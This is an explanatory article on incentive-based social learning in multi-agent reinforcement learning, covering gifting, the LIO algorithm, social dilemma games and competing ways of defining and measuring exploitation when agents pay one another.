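# Exploitation through learned incentives: how agents that reward one another can turn the payments against cooperation

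## What is incentive-based social learning, and how does an agent learn what to pay?

Incentive-based social learning is a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Its agents can reward one another in addition to receiving the usual rewards from the environment, and each adjusts its behaviour to the total it receives. In this literature, an incentive is a reward that one agent (the giver) sends to another (the recipient) to change what the recipient learns to do. An agent can be both giver and recipient.

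*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a "gift" to the list of actions open to each agent. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an algorithm in which an agent learns a separate function for setting its payments. Both papers address situations where self-interested learners do badly because none of them has a reason to cooperate, and where the right payment might give them one.

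An agent that sets part of another agent's reward influences what that agent learns. Its payments can therefore bring about cooperation, but they could also lead the recipient to do work that benefits only the payer. Finding out whether they do requires knowing how a payment enters the recipient's learning and how the payer works out what to pay.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ just below 1. The agent's goal is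 to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort the methods for finding such a policy into two families. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate how much return each action will lead to and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the policy itself. LIO belongs to the second family, and its central trick depends on how the basic policy-based method, the policy gradient, works:

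$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the expected return, and Q for the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The term with the logarithm is the direction that moves the parameters to make action a more probable. The formula averages these directions, giving more weight to actions followed by higher returns. The agent plays an episode, computes this average from what happened, moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction, and plays again. A common refinement, the actor-critic method, adds a second network that estimates the returns, which makes the steps less noisy.

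An agent's policy update depends on its rewards, so anyone who can change those rewards can change the direction in which the policy moves, by an amount that can be calculated.

Learning gets harder when several agents learn at once, because from each agent's perspective the environment keeps changing as the others change their policies. An independent learner ignores this problem. It treats the other agents as part of the environment and learns only from its environment reward, which is the reward the game itself gives. Independent learning is simple and scales well, but in many games it leads agents to an outcome that all of them would prefer to avoid.

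### Two meanings of "social learning"

"Social learning" usually means learning by watching others. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of the early research, gives the example of fish that find food in unfamiliar water by heading for clusters of fish already feeding. Recent machine-learning papers still use the term that way. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) study how quickly agents learn to rely on social information under different levels of uncertainty. Karimian, Mirzaei and colleagues, in *Who to Learn from*, describe a method in which an agent sees other agents' decisions but not their rewards.

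Chelărescu's review extended the term "social learning" to algorithms that let agents reshape one another's reward functions. Chelărescu's master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), followed in the same year. It defines social learning as any multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm in which agents learn from rewards that other agents give them as well as from the environment's. "Incentive-based social learning" uses the term in this sense.

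The two kinds of social learning expose an agent to different risks. An imitator may get bad information from others, but it can still find out from its own reward whether the copied behaviour is beneficial. An agent that receives incentives lacks that check, because other agents influence it by changing its reward, which is its only way to tell good behaviour from bad.

### Social dilemmas and the three games

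In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Du and colleagues give the standard test for a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

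The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first agent's number first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, the game meets every condition of the test and contains both greed and fear. An agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Two independent learners therefore drift to mutual defection and a joint reward of −4 a round, although mutual cooperation would give them −2. The experiments use a repeated version, in which the agents play five rounds per episode and see what both did in the previous round.

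In most real dilemmas, an agent has to learn a whole course of behaviour rather than make a single choice between two options, and cooperating may mean taking a long series of actions in the right place. Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. The other two games are of this type, and both require the agents to divide the work.

Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room, a minimal game, for this purpose. Agents begin at a start position and can move to a lever or a door. The door opens only while a set number of agents are at the lever. An agent that reaches the open door receives +10 and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 for going to the lever or for making a wasted move, such as walking to a closed door. Staying put has no penalty, and the episode ends after five steps if nobody has escaped. ER(N, M) denotes a game with N agents in which M must be at the lever, so the two-agent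 game is ER(2,1) and the three-agent game is ER(3,2).

The best possible collective return is 10 − 1 = 9 in ER(2,1) and 10 − 2 = 8 in ER(3,2), but it is split unevenly. An agent that is at the lever when another one escapes ends with −1 from the game itself, one point less than if it had never moved. The agents cannot share the prize by taking turns at the door within a single episode, so only a payment from another agent can make pulling the lever worthwhile for the agent that pulls it.

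Cleanup is larger and more like a video game. Two agents move around a grid of 7 by 7 or 10 by 10 squares, with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. An agent earns +1 for each apple it collects. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops entirely when the waste reaches a threshold. Each 50-step episode starts with the waste above that threshold and no apples. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but earns nothing for doing so. In this version, Yang and colleagues fixed the agents' orientation so that the beam reaches the waste only from the river side. An agent that is cleaning is therefore away from the apples, and the other agent is free to pick them.

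### Gifting

Lupu and Precup observed that multi-agent research had inherited from the single-agent case the assumption that rewards come only from the environment, which rules out gifts, trades and negotiated deals. They dropped this assumption in the simplest way they could think of, by giving each agent one additional action, the gift. Each agent learns when to use it through a standard learning algorithm. A gift is a reward that an agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action.

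They compared three rules for where the gift comes from. Under the zero-sum rule, giving a gift of value g immediately reduces the giver's reward by g, and an agent may give as often as it likes. Under the fixed-budget rule, every agent starts the episode with an allowance that it can use only for gifts, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward. The replenishable budget starts at zero and grows with the environment rewards the agent collects. The zero-sum rule only transfers existing reward, but both budget rules add new reward to the system, and a big enough budget could distract the agents from the task.

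Lupu and Precup tested gifting in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so a patch stripped bare yields nothing more. Each agent has a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam with the same range that splits a gift of 1 among all agents it reaches. Agents without gifting, and agents with either kind of budget, went through a long collapse between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training, when they ate the field bare. Agents with zero-sum gifting had only a dip in performance and settled at their best level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

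Part of the effect came from tagging, rather than from agents paying one another to hold back. Early in training, the agents explore by choosing many actions at random, so they give gifts they would not otherwise give. Under the zero-sum rule, each of these gifts lowers the giver's reward if another agent is within range. Lupu and Precup think the agents therefore learned early on to tag whoever stood in front of them, so that there was nobody to give to. Skilled tagging later reduced the number of agents in the field and let the apples recover. There is some evidence for restraint as well. When Lupu and Precup ran the saved agents again with both beams disabled, they found that the zero-sum agents had become greedy pickers more slowly than the others. But these results come from one game and four sets of training settings, and the two mechanisms are hard to separate.

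Under every rule, the agents had almost stopped giving gifts by the end of training. Lupu and Precup explain this as a best response, since any single agent does better by accepting others' gifts and keeping its own rewards. The agents also could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those who gave in return.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) supports this with a proof that zero-sum gifting adds no new pure-strategy Nash equilibria to a game played once. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and "pure" means that the choices involve no randomness.) In a single simultaneous round, the other player's move cannot depend on the gift, so the giver would always do better to make the same move and keep the money. In a repeated game, new equilibria can appear because an agent can make its later behaviour conditional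 on a gift it has received.

Researchers still use these rules. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) includes both a zero-sum and a budget variant. In both, each agent chooses its ordinary move and makes a separate yes-or-no decision about giving a gift.

### Why a "give reward" action is hard to learn

Yang and colleagues identified a reason that ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with gifts, even where a gift would bring the giver a large return. Suppose that in ER(2,1) the second agent goes to the lever while exploring, and the first agent sees this move and sends it +2. The second agent's learning rule then makes it slightly more likely to choose the lever next time. After enough repetitions it does so reliably, and from then on the first agent can collect its 10 in every episode.

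The first agent's learning rule does not account for any of this. It credits an action with the rewards that come later in the same episode, and the gift changes nothing in that episode because the second agent has already moved. If giving reduces the giver's own reward, the episode contains a loss and no gain. The benefit comes many episodes later, when it looks like an unrelated change in the environment. The agent may still arrive at generous behaviour by chance and stay there to its own advantage, but the learning rule does not consistently move it in that direction.

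LIO addresses this problem by no longer treating payment as an action. In their survey, Du and colleagues put gifting under methods that give agents a regard for others or modify others' rewards, and LIO under methods in which an agent considers how it will affect its co-players' future behaviour. The second group overlaps with opponent shaping, which means choosing actions or incentives for their effect on what another agent will learn. Gifting lets agents pay one another, and LIO adds a way to work out how a payment will affect the recipient.

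### Learning to Incentivize Others, step by step

Every LIO agent has two separate parts, an ordinary policy and an incentive function. The policy, with parameters θ, chooses the agent's actions. The incentive function, with parameters η, is a neural network that takes the agent's observations and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs one payment for each of them. Yang and colleagues kept each payment between zero and a maximum of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other two games, high enough to outweigh whatever an agent loses by cooperating. An agent can therefore reward others or withhold rewards, but it cannot fine them or pay itself.

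Training repeats a cycle of four steps. First, all agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions. At each time step agent j receives

$$r^{j}_t \;=\; r^{j,\text{env}}_t \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} p^{\,i\to j}_t$$

which is its environment reward plus a payment p from every other agent i. The giver's incentive function sets each payment, based on what the giver observes and on what the other agents have just done.

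In the second step each agent, in its role as recipient, updates its policy by the policy gradient:

$$\hat\theta^{j} \;=\; \theta^{j} + \beta \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta^j}\log \pi^{j}\!\left(a^j_t\mid o^j_t\right)\, G^{j}_t$$

The step size is β, and G is the agent's return from time t onwards, including payments. The recipient updates as any reinforcement learner would, treating a point from another agent the same as a point from an apple.

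In the third step, the agents play a new episode with the updated policies. This episode gives LIO a sample that a gifting agent doesn't have, showing how the recipients behave after the payments have changed their policies.

Fourth, each agent in its role as giver adjusts its incentive function so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Big] \;-\; \alpha\, L(\eta^i)$$

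The first term is the giver's own environment return in the new episode, and the second is a penalty for the payments it made in the first episode. The cycle then repeats with the new policies and incentive functions.

How can the giver tell which way to adjust its payments, when η appears nowhere in its own policy? It uses the chain rule of calculus:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^{j}\right)^{T} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

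The first factor is how recipient j's new policy would have changed if the payments had been slightly different. It can be computed because the recipient's update is a known formula that depends on the payments through G. The second factor is how the giver's return would change if the recipient's policy changed slightly, which the giver can estimate from the new episode. Their product links a payment to the giver's later gain through the recipient's learning, a connection that the plain "give reward" action misses. The sum has one term for each recipient, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

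The giver's objective does not include the recipient's own return, which matters to the giver only insofar as it steers the recipient's next policy update. By this standard, a payment is good if it changes the recipient's policy in a way that raises the giver's return, whether or not it covers the recipient's costs. The objective also excludes payments the giver receives from others, because the giver's policy already deals with those.

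LIO closely resembles an earlier algorithm, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018, in which an agent also anticipates how an opponent will learn. A LOLA agent can influence the opponent only through its ordinary actions, so shaping the opponent's learning can conflict with playing the game well. A LIO agent can also influence others through the rewards it gives them. LOLA relies on a prediction of the opponent's next learning step, while LIO waits until the other agent has actually updated.

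All of this requires the giver to know a lot about the recipients. In the basic version, the giver has access to their parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which each agent fits a model of the other's policy to the actions it has observed, then differentiates through an imagined update of that model. Even then, the giver has to know what the other agent observes, what rewards it gets, and that it learns by reinforcement.

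### What a payment costs the giver

The cost term L adds up the sizes of all payments in the episode, discounted over time. It is in the same units as the rewards, so when its weight α is 1, a payment of 2 counts against the giver as much as a loss of 2 in the game. Yang and colleagues include this cost in the objective for the incentive function but not in the one for the policy because, they reason, the policy does not determine what the agent pays.

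They found α difficult to set because the cost takes effect at once, while the benefits of paying appear only after both sides have had time to learn. If α is large, the payments shrink to zero before the agents learn what paying can achieve. If α is zero, giving carries no penalty, and the giver may hand out rewards that serve no purpose. The published settings differ by game. α was 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room it was 1.0, but a separate optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes) handled the cost part, at a tenth of the learning rate for the rest of the incentive function.

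At a weight of 0.0001, the largest possible payment in Cleanup, 2 points, counts as only 0.0002 points in the giver's objective, while an apple counts as 1, so paying is nearly free. Chelărescu's thesis describes LIO's incentives as coming out of the giver's own return, and they can be subtracted there for accounting purposes, but how strongly they affect the giver's learning depends on α. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO giver is more like an agent with an unlimited gift budget than one under Lupu and Precup's zero-sum rule.

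In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) asked for a systematic study of α, which sets the cost of giving rewards, and suspected that the split into roles depends on it. The reviewer thought that if paying cost less, the agents might specialise less and the group might earn less. Another reviewer wanted to know what the currency of reward would be in the real world, or even in a simulated game world. In the experiments, the giver adds a number to another program's reward. Agents with different owners would have to pay each other in something the recipient already values and the giver can part with.

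### The Prisoner's Dilemma worked through

In most games, the interaction between the four steps is hard to analyze. The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to analyze exactly, and Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in it. The proof covers a version without memory, where each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating.

Call agent 2's probability θ. Agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount η_C whenever agent 2 cooperates and η_D whenever it defects. If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gets −1 from the game for cooperating and 0 for defecting, a difference of −1. If agent 1 defects, the figures are −3 and −2, again a difference of −1. Cooperation always costs agent 2 exactly 1 point compared with defection, whatever agent 1 does. Adding the payments gives its policy update:

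$$\hat\theta \;=\; \theta + \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\left(\eta_C-\eta_D-1\right)$$

Agent 2 moves towards cooperation when the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, and away from it when the difference is less than 1. Suppose agent 1 begins with arbitrary payments of 0.5 for cooperation and 0.2 for defection. The difference is 0.3, which is 0.7 below the threshold, so agent 2 defects more and more. If the payments change to 1.4 and 0, the difference is 0.4 above the threshold, and agent 2 starts to cooperate more.

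Will agent 1 find its way from the first pair of payments to the second? Agent 2's cooperation improves agent 1's environment reward from −3 to −1 if agent 1 is cooperating, and from −2 to 0 if it is defecting. Either way it is worth 2 points. Putting this value through the chain rule, with κ for the giver's step size, gives the change in the payments at each update:

$$\eta_C \leftarrow \eta_C + \frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \eta_D \leftarrow \eta_D - \frac{2\kappa\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

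The reward agent 1 gives agent 2 for cooperating rises, and the reward it gives for defecting falls, by the same fixed amount every time. The gap between the two eventually exceeds 1, and from then on agent 2's probability of cooperating only rises. Agent 2 does the same for agent 1, so each in effect changes the other's payoffs until cooperation is the better move.

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the game's simple payoffs. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other side's by 2, whatever anyone else does. In most games both amounts would vary with the situation. The proof also has no cost term for the giver's payments, so nothing pushes them back down, and the proof doesn't show what happens to a worker's pay once it has learned to work.

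The result held when the agents learned from sampled episodes instead of exact formulas. Across 20 independent runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the joint reward of −2 that mutual cooperation yields. When one of the two was replaced with a plain policy gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and paid the other to cooperate.

### Escape Room: near-optimal for the group

In the symmetric Escape Room, all agents start out alike, and any of them can end up at the lever or the door. Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times. LIO agents reached collective returns near the maximum, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly. A NeurIPS reviewer had complained that the largest experiment involved only three agents. The final paper includes ER(5,3), where LIO again reached the optimum, a total of 17 with two agents going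 through the door and three at the lever.

The comparison methods did worse. Independent policy gradient learners never cooperated. They either stayed at the start or went straight to a closed door, and their collective return was negative. Policy gradient agents with an added "give reward" action found the solution only sometimes, with large differences between runs, and it mattered little whether the amount given was fixed or chosen by the agent. LOLA agents with the same added action also succeeded only occasionally. Being able to give reward makes the solution possible, but an ordinary learning rule finds it only by luck, which fits the account of delayed effects.

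Some of LIO's advantage may come from tuning. The researchers tuned each method separately, which is fair, but LIO ended up with more exploration than its rivals. At the end of training in the three-agent game, LIO agents still chose actions at random 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for plain policy gradient agents. However, the search also covered high exploration for the rivals, and LIO's success in nearly every run, compared with only a few for them, is a qualitative difference.

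To find out what incentives the agents had learned to give, Yang and colleagues classed each agent at the end of training as a "Cooperator" or a "Winner", depending on whether it preferred the lever or the door, and examined the payments it had received during training. Cooperators had been paid for pulling the lever and received almost nothing for other actions. Payments to Winners fell to almost nothing, since a Cooperator gains nothing by paying another agent to go through the door. But a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that with three agents, Winners seemed to have received about as much for pulling the lever as Cooperators had. The agents also divided the labour in Cleanup, where one cleaned the river while the other picked apples and paid the cleaner.

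Collective return is a poor measure of how each agent fared. In the two-agent game, if the agent at the door pays the agent at the lever an amount p, their net returns (environment rewards plus incentives received minus incentives given) are 10 − p and p − 1, which add up to 9 for every value of p. When p is 2, the agent at the door ends the episode with 8 and the agent at the lever with 1. When p is 0, they end with 10 and −1, and the agent at the lever would have done better to stay where it was, yet both outcomes count as the global optimum.

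### The problem the designers left open

In a closing statement on the broader impact of their work, Yang and colleagues note that the agents still maximise their individual rewards, and that it remains an open question how to keep one of them from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others". They suggest looking for connections with research on reward tampering, in which agents interfere with the process that gives them their reward. In a review that starts from Yang and colleagues' remark, Chelărescu argued that the method's safety needs study before anyone deploys it.

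LIO assumes that recipients cannot reject an incentive, so every payment enters the recipient's next policy update at full value. Yang and colleagues leave this issue to future work, and imagine a more intelligent agent that accepts some incentives and rejects others according to how it judges the other agents' behaviour.

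## How can exploitation be defined and measured?

An agent that cannot refuse payments may still benefit from them, so its lack of choice doesn't settle whether it is exploited. People who call an arrangement exploitative usually mean one of three things. The agents' returns may be unequal, which requires only a comparison to establish. The split may be unfair, which requires a standard for how the returns should be divided. Or one agent may be worse off than it would have been without the arrangement, which requires an estimate of what its return would have been.

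One of these claims can be true when another is false. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other serves six. The outcome is unequal, although both made the same choice and neither gained at the other's expense. Two agents can also share a loss equally, leaving both worse off than if they had done nothing. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than she would be without it, yet most people would say the seller treated her unfairly.

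### What counts as taking unfair advantage

The hiker example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It draws on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who pointed out in 1996 that exploitation can benefit both sides. Exploitation is harmful if it leaves the victim worse off than before, and mutually beneficial if it leaves both sides better off on terms that are unfair to one of them. The hiker is better off than she would be with no sale but worse off than with a fair one, so whether she counts as better or worse off depends on which of these two baselines one uses.

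The fair-sale baseline needs an account of fairness, and philosophers don't agree on one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Richard Arneson's remark that there will be as many conceptions of exploitation as there are theories of how people should treat one another. A natural candidate is an equal split of the surplus, which is the total that both sides gain from dealing with each other. Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, the worker needs $2 to subsist, and the wage is $3. The surplus is $8, of which the employer gets $7 and the worker gets $1. The split is almost the same in two-player Escape Room when the payment is 2, with the door agent keeping 8 of the 9 points of surplus and the lever agent getting 1.

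The equal-split test gives the wrong answer for the hiker, though. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the surplus and the seller gets 0.1 percent, so the test would classify her as the exploiter.

Another approach asks what rational bargainers would agree on. John Nash's solution picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the status quo, which is what each would get without a deal:

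$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)$$

Here x is what an agent gets under the deal and d is its outside option. In Escape Room, a payment p leaves the door agent with a net return of 10 − p and the lever agent with p − 1. If both outside options are 0, the product is largest at p = 5.5, which gives each agent 4.5. If the door agent's outside option is −1 and the lever agent's is still 0, the best payment rises to 6, because the door agent has more to lose without a deal. The usual objection is that this method takes the status quo as given. A traveller whose hotel room has just been burgled may have to sell her phone for far less than it is worth, and under the Nash solution her desperation is a weak bargaining position like any other.

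Wertheimer defines a fair price as what a good or service would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or gaps in information. A two-agent game has no market, so the fair payment depends on which market we imagine. If many pairs played Escape Room and agents willing to pull the lever were plentiful, they would undercut one another until p was barely above 1. If such agents were scarce, the others would bid p up to nearly 10. If every agent could do either job and switch at will, nobody would pull the lever for less than the door agent kept, and p would settle at 5.5. Agents in the symmetric game start out interchangeable, which gives some support for 5.5 as a fair payment.

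The economist John Roemer instead asks what would happen if a group left society. *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (Roemer, 2020) gives three conditions for capitalist exploitation. The exploited group would be better off if it withdrew with its per capita share of society's productive assets. The rest of society would be worse off if it withdrew with its own per capita share. The rest would also be worse off if the exploited group left with only what it already owned. Other versions of the test change what the group may take. For feudal exploitation, Roemer imagines serfs leaving with their own land and labour.

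In two-player Escape Room, every version of the test gives the same result. An agent on its own cannot open the door, whatever assets it takes along, so its best option is to stay put and get 0. The lever agent would therefore gain by leaving if p were below 1, and the door agent would gain by leaving if p were above 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* quotes Roemer linking this test to the core of a game, the set of splits that no group could improve on by withdrawing. In Escape Room, the core consists of every payment from 1 to 10.

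Roemer's test applies to groups as well as individuals, so it can detect exploitation that any measure applied to one agent at a time would miss. In a four-agent version of the game that needs only one agent at the lever, two of the agents might get 1 point each. Neither would gain by leaving alone, since each would then get 0. But together they could leave, play the two-agent game and earn 9.

Most philosophers who add conditions about the exploiter require that it benefit, which distinguishes exploitation from plain abuse. Benjamin Ferguson also requires that the exploiter believe, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other side. Nothing in LIO corresponds to such a belief, so for these agents "exploitation" can only describe an outcome.

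According to the non-worseness claim, mutually beneficial exploitation can't be worse than not dealing at all, so if the seller had every right to walk past the hiker, selling her the water at a terrible price is no worse than walking past. Most philosophers who write about exploitation are sceptical of this claim. It also covers only consensual dealings, and a LIO recipient doesn't consent to anything.

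### Chelărescu's exploitation measure

Chelărescu turned the third claim, that an agent is worse off than without the arrangement, into a number. For agent i in episode t of training, the measure is

$$e^i_t=\max\left(0,\;G^i_{t,\text{AC}}-G^i_{t,\text{SL}}\right)$$

The first G is the agent's return when it learns as an independent actor-critic agent, and the second is its return under incentive-based social learning. A positive value means the agent would have done better without incentives. If it did at least as well with them, the measure is 0.

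Chelărescu also defines a fair incentive as one that at least covers the recipient's opportunity cost, meaning what the recipient gives up by not following a competitive policy that rejects every payment. This is a weak standard of fairness. In Escape Room, if the lever agent would otherwise stay put and get 0, a payment of exactly 1 meets the definition, even though it leaves the lever agent with 0 and the door agent with 9. In Wertheimer's terms, the definition rules out harmful exploitation but permits mutually beneficial exploitation.

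The measure also leaves out who gained. An agent that loses points because its partner learned badly gets the same score as one whose partner took the points, though philosophers would usually call only the second agent exploited.

Setting negative values to zero biases the measure upward when results are noisy. Suppose incentives make no difference on average, but random variation leaves an agent 1 point better off in half the runs and 1 point worse off in the other half. The average difference is 0, but the average of the measure is 0.5. Noise alone therefore produces a positive exploitation score, and the score rises with the amount of noise. Averaging the difference over many runs before setting negative values to zero would avoid this.

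### Three payments compared

The most common measure of inequality in this literature is the equality index, which appeared in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017):

$$E = 1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|R^i-R^j\right|}{2N\sum_{i}R^i}$$

R is an agent's return and N is the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, the standard economic measure of inequality, so E is 1 when all returns are equal. With two agents, the formula reduces to E = 1 − |R₁ − R₂| / (2(R₁ + R₂)).

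For three payments in Escape Room with the usual door prize of 10, the yardsticks give these results:

| | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door agent's net return | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Lever agent's net return | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lowest return | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Equality index | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Product of gains, outside options 0 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Product of gains, outside options −1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
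| Lever agent's exploitation measure, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever agent's exploitation measure, baseline −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum stays at 9, while the lowest return, the equality index and the product all rise with the payment. The exploitation measure gives the same result for a payment of 1 as for a payment of 5, and with a baseline of −1 it also gives that result for no payment.

The equality index cannot fall below 0.5 for two agents whose returns are not negative. A payment of 1, which Chelărescu would call fair, produces this minimum. A payment of 5 is hypothetical because LIO limits each payment in this game to 2. If the agents escape in a single step, the lever agent receives at most one payment, so the index cannot rise above 0.61.

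The product makes sense only when neither agent is below its outside option, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If both agents end with −1 and their outside options are 0, the product is 1, which is higher than the 0 it gives for p = 1.

The sum, the product and the lowest return all belong to one family of yardsticks, known as alpha-fairness. If x is an agent's gain over its outside option, the formula is

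$$W_\alpha=\sum_i \frac{x_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1),\qquad W_1=\sum_i \log x_i$$

When α is 0, only the total gain counts. When α is 1, the formula ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. As α increases further, the formula gives more weight to the agent that gains least, and in the limit only that agent's gain counts. This α is unrelated to the cost weight in LIO.

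In Escape Room, a payment moves points from one agent to the other without changing the total. If both agents have the same outside option, a payment of 5.5 ranks highest under every α above 0, and all payments rank equally when α is 0. The choice of α starts to matter in games where more equal shares mean a smaller total, because it then determines how much of the total is worth giving up for equality.

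### The baseline decides the verdict

With a door prize of 10, Chelărescu's independent learners both went to the closed door and got −1 each. When Chelărescu cut the prize to 1.1 and changed nothing else, both learned to stay where they were and got 0 each.

If the other agent is at the lever with probability q, and we ignore everything after the first move, going to the door wins the prize with probability q and loses 1 point otherwise. With a prize of 10, this beats staying put when q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a prize of 1.1, q has to be above about 48 percent. Early in training, an agent that picks at random among three places goes to the lever about a third of the time, which is often enough to make the door attractive when the prize is 10 but not when it is 1.1. Once both agents have learned to rush to the door, neither is at the lever, and each loses 1 point.

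An agent that pulls the lever for no pay ends with −1. With a prize of 10, its exploitation measure is −1 − (−1) = 0, so it counts as unexploited. With a prize of 1.1, the measure is 0 − (−1) = 1, so it counts as exploited, as one of the LIO agents did in Chelărescu's experiment. The agent does the same work for the same return in both games, but its partner gains 10 in the game where the agent counts as unexploited and only 1.1 in the game where it counts as exploited.

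Chelărescu chose the smaller prize because of this difficulty, noting that exploitation isn't always straightforward to show. But changing the test game doesn't fully solve the problem, because the measure compares an agent with what a particular algorithm happens to learn, and the algorithm can learn something foolish. The independent learners took −1 when they could have had 0 by never moving. The baseline may also vary within the same game. The independent learners that Yang and colleagues trained in the original game did not all rush to the door, so the same unpaid lever agent could count as exploited when compared with one training run and unexploited when compared with another.

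Yang and colleagues also built an asymmetric version of the game with fixed roles, which remove the temptation to rush. One agent can only stay put or pull the lever, and the other can only wait or go to the door. The prize is still 10, but an independent learner in the first role learns to stay put and gets 0. An agent that pulls the lever and receives no reward from the other is exploited by 1 point relative to that baseline.

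An alternative baseline is the return that an agent could guarantee itself whatever the others did. This is 0 in both symmetric versions of Escape Room, so an unpaid lever agent counts as exploited by 1 point in each, which seems right. In Cleanup, this baseline is too low. An agent can't be sure of getting any apples, because another agent might reach them all first, yet Chelărescu's independent learners earned 5 points each. An agent that earned 1 point under an incentive scheme would therefore not count as exploited, even though it would be worse off than without the scheme. It seems best to report both baselines and say where they disagree.

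### Who refuses, and when

Chelărescu's formula and the accompanying explanation use different baselines. The formula's baseline is a run in which all agents are independent learners, while the explanation's is how a single agent would have fared had it rejected the others' incentives. A third possible baseline is how the agent would fare if it took part for a while and then refused the incentives from then on.

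Suppose two LIO agents have learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their payments to each other cancel out, so each has a net return of −1 a round. Without incentives, both would have defected and received −2 each. The exploitation measure is 0 for each agent, and the incentives have helped them both.

Suppose instead that one of them stops making and accepting payments and defects. Its partner has learned to cooperate and at first keeps cooperating, so the defector gets 0, which is 1 point more than before. By this standard the defector was being exploited, and by symmetry so was its partner, even though they treated each other identically. The verdict also depends on when the payoffs are compared. Once the partner learns to defect too, both get −2 again, and the agent that dropped out is worse off than before.

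A baseline in which one agent ignores all payments from the start of training has a similar flaw. In symmetric Escape Room, that agent may well end up at the door, because its partner still responds to payments and can be drawn to the lever. Its return could be as high as 10. Against that baseline, even a lever agent that receives 5 and ends with 4 would count as exploited, by as much as 6 points.

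Both kinds of one-sided refusal let the agent free-ride on others who keep cooperating, which is tempting by definition in a social dilemma. Comparisons with these refusals are useful for deciding whether a given agent should accept the payments on offer. To show that an incentive scheme leaves some agents worse off, it is better to compare it with a world where nobody uses incentives, provided the baseline learners behave sensibly.

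A test of refusal also has to specify what happens to the agent's policy. If a lever agent stops receiving payments but keeps its learned policy, it still pulls the lever and nothing improves. If it can relearn while its partner waits at the door, it will learn that staying put earns 0, and an unpaid lever agent then counts as exploited with either prize.

### Where the equality index breaks down

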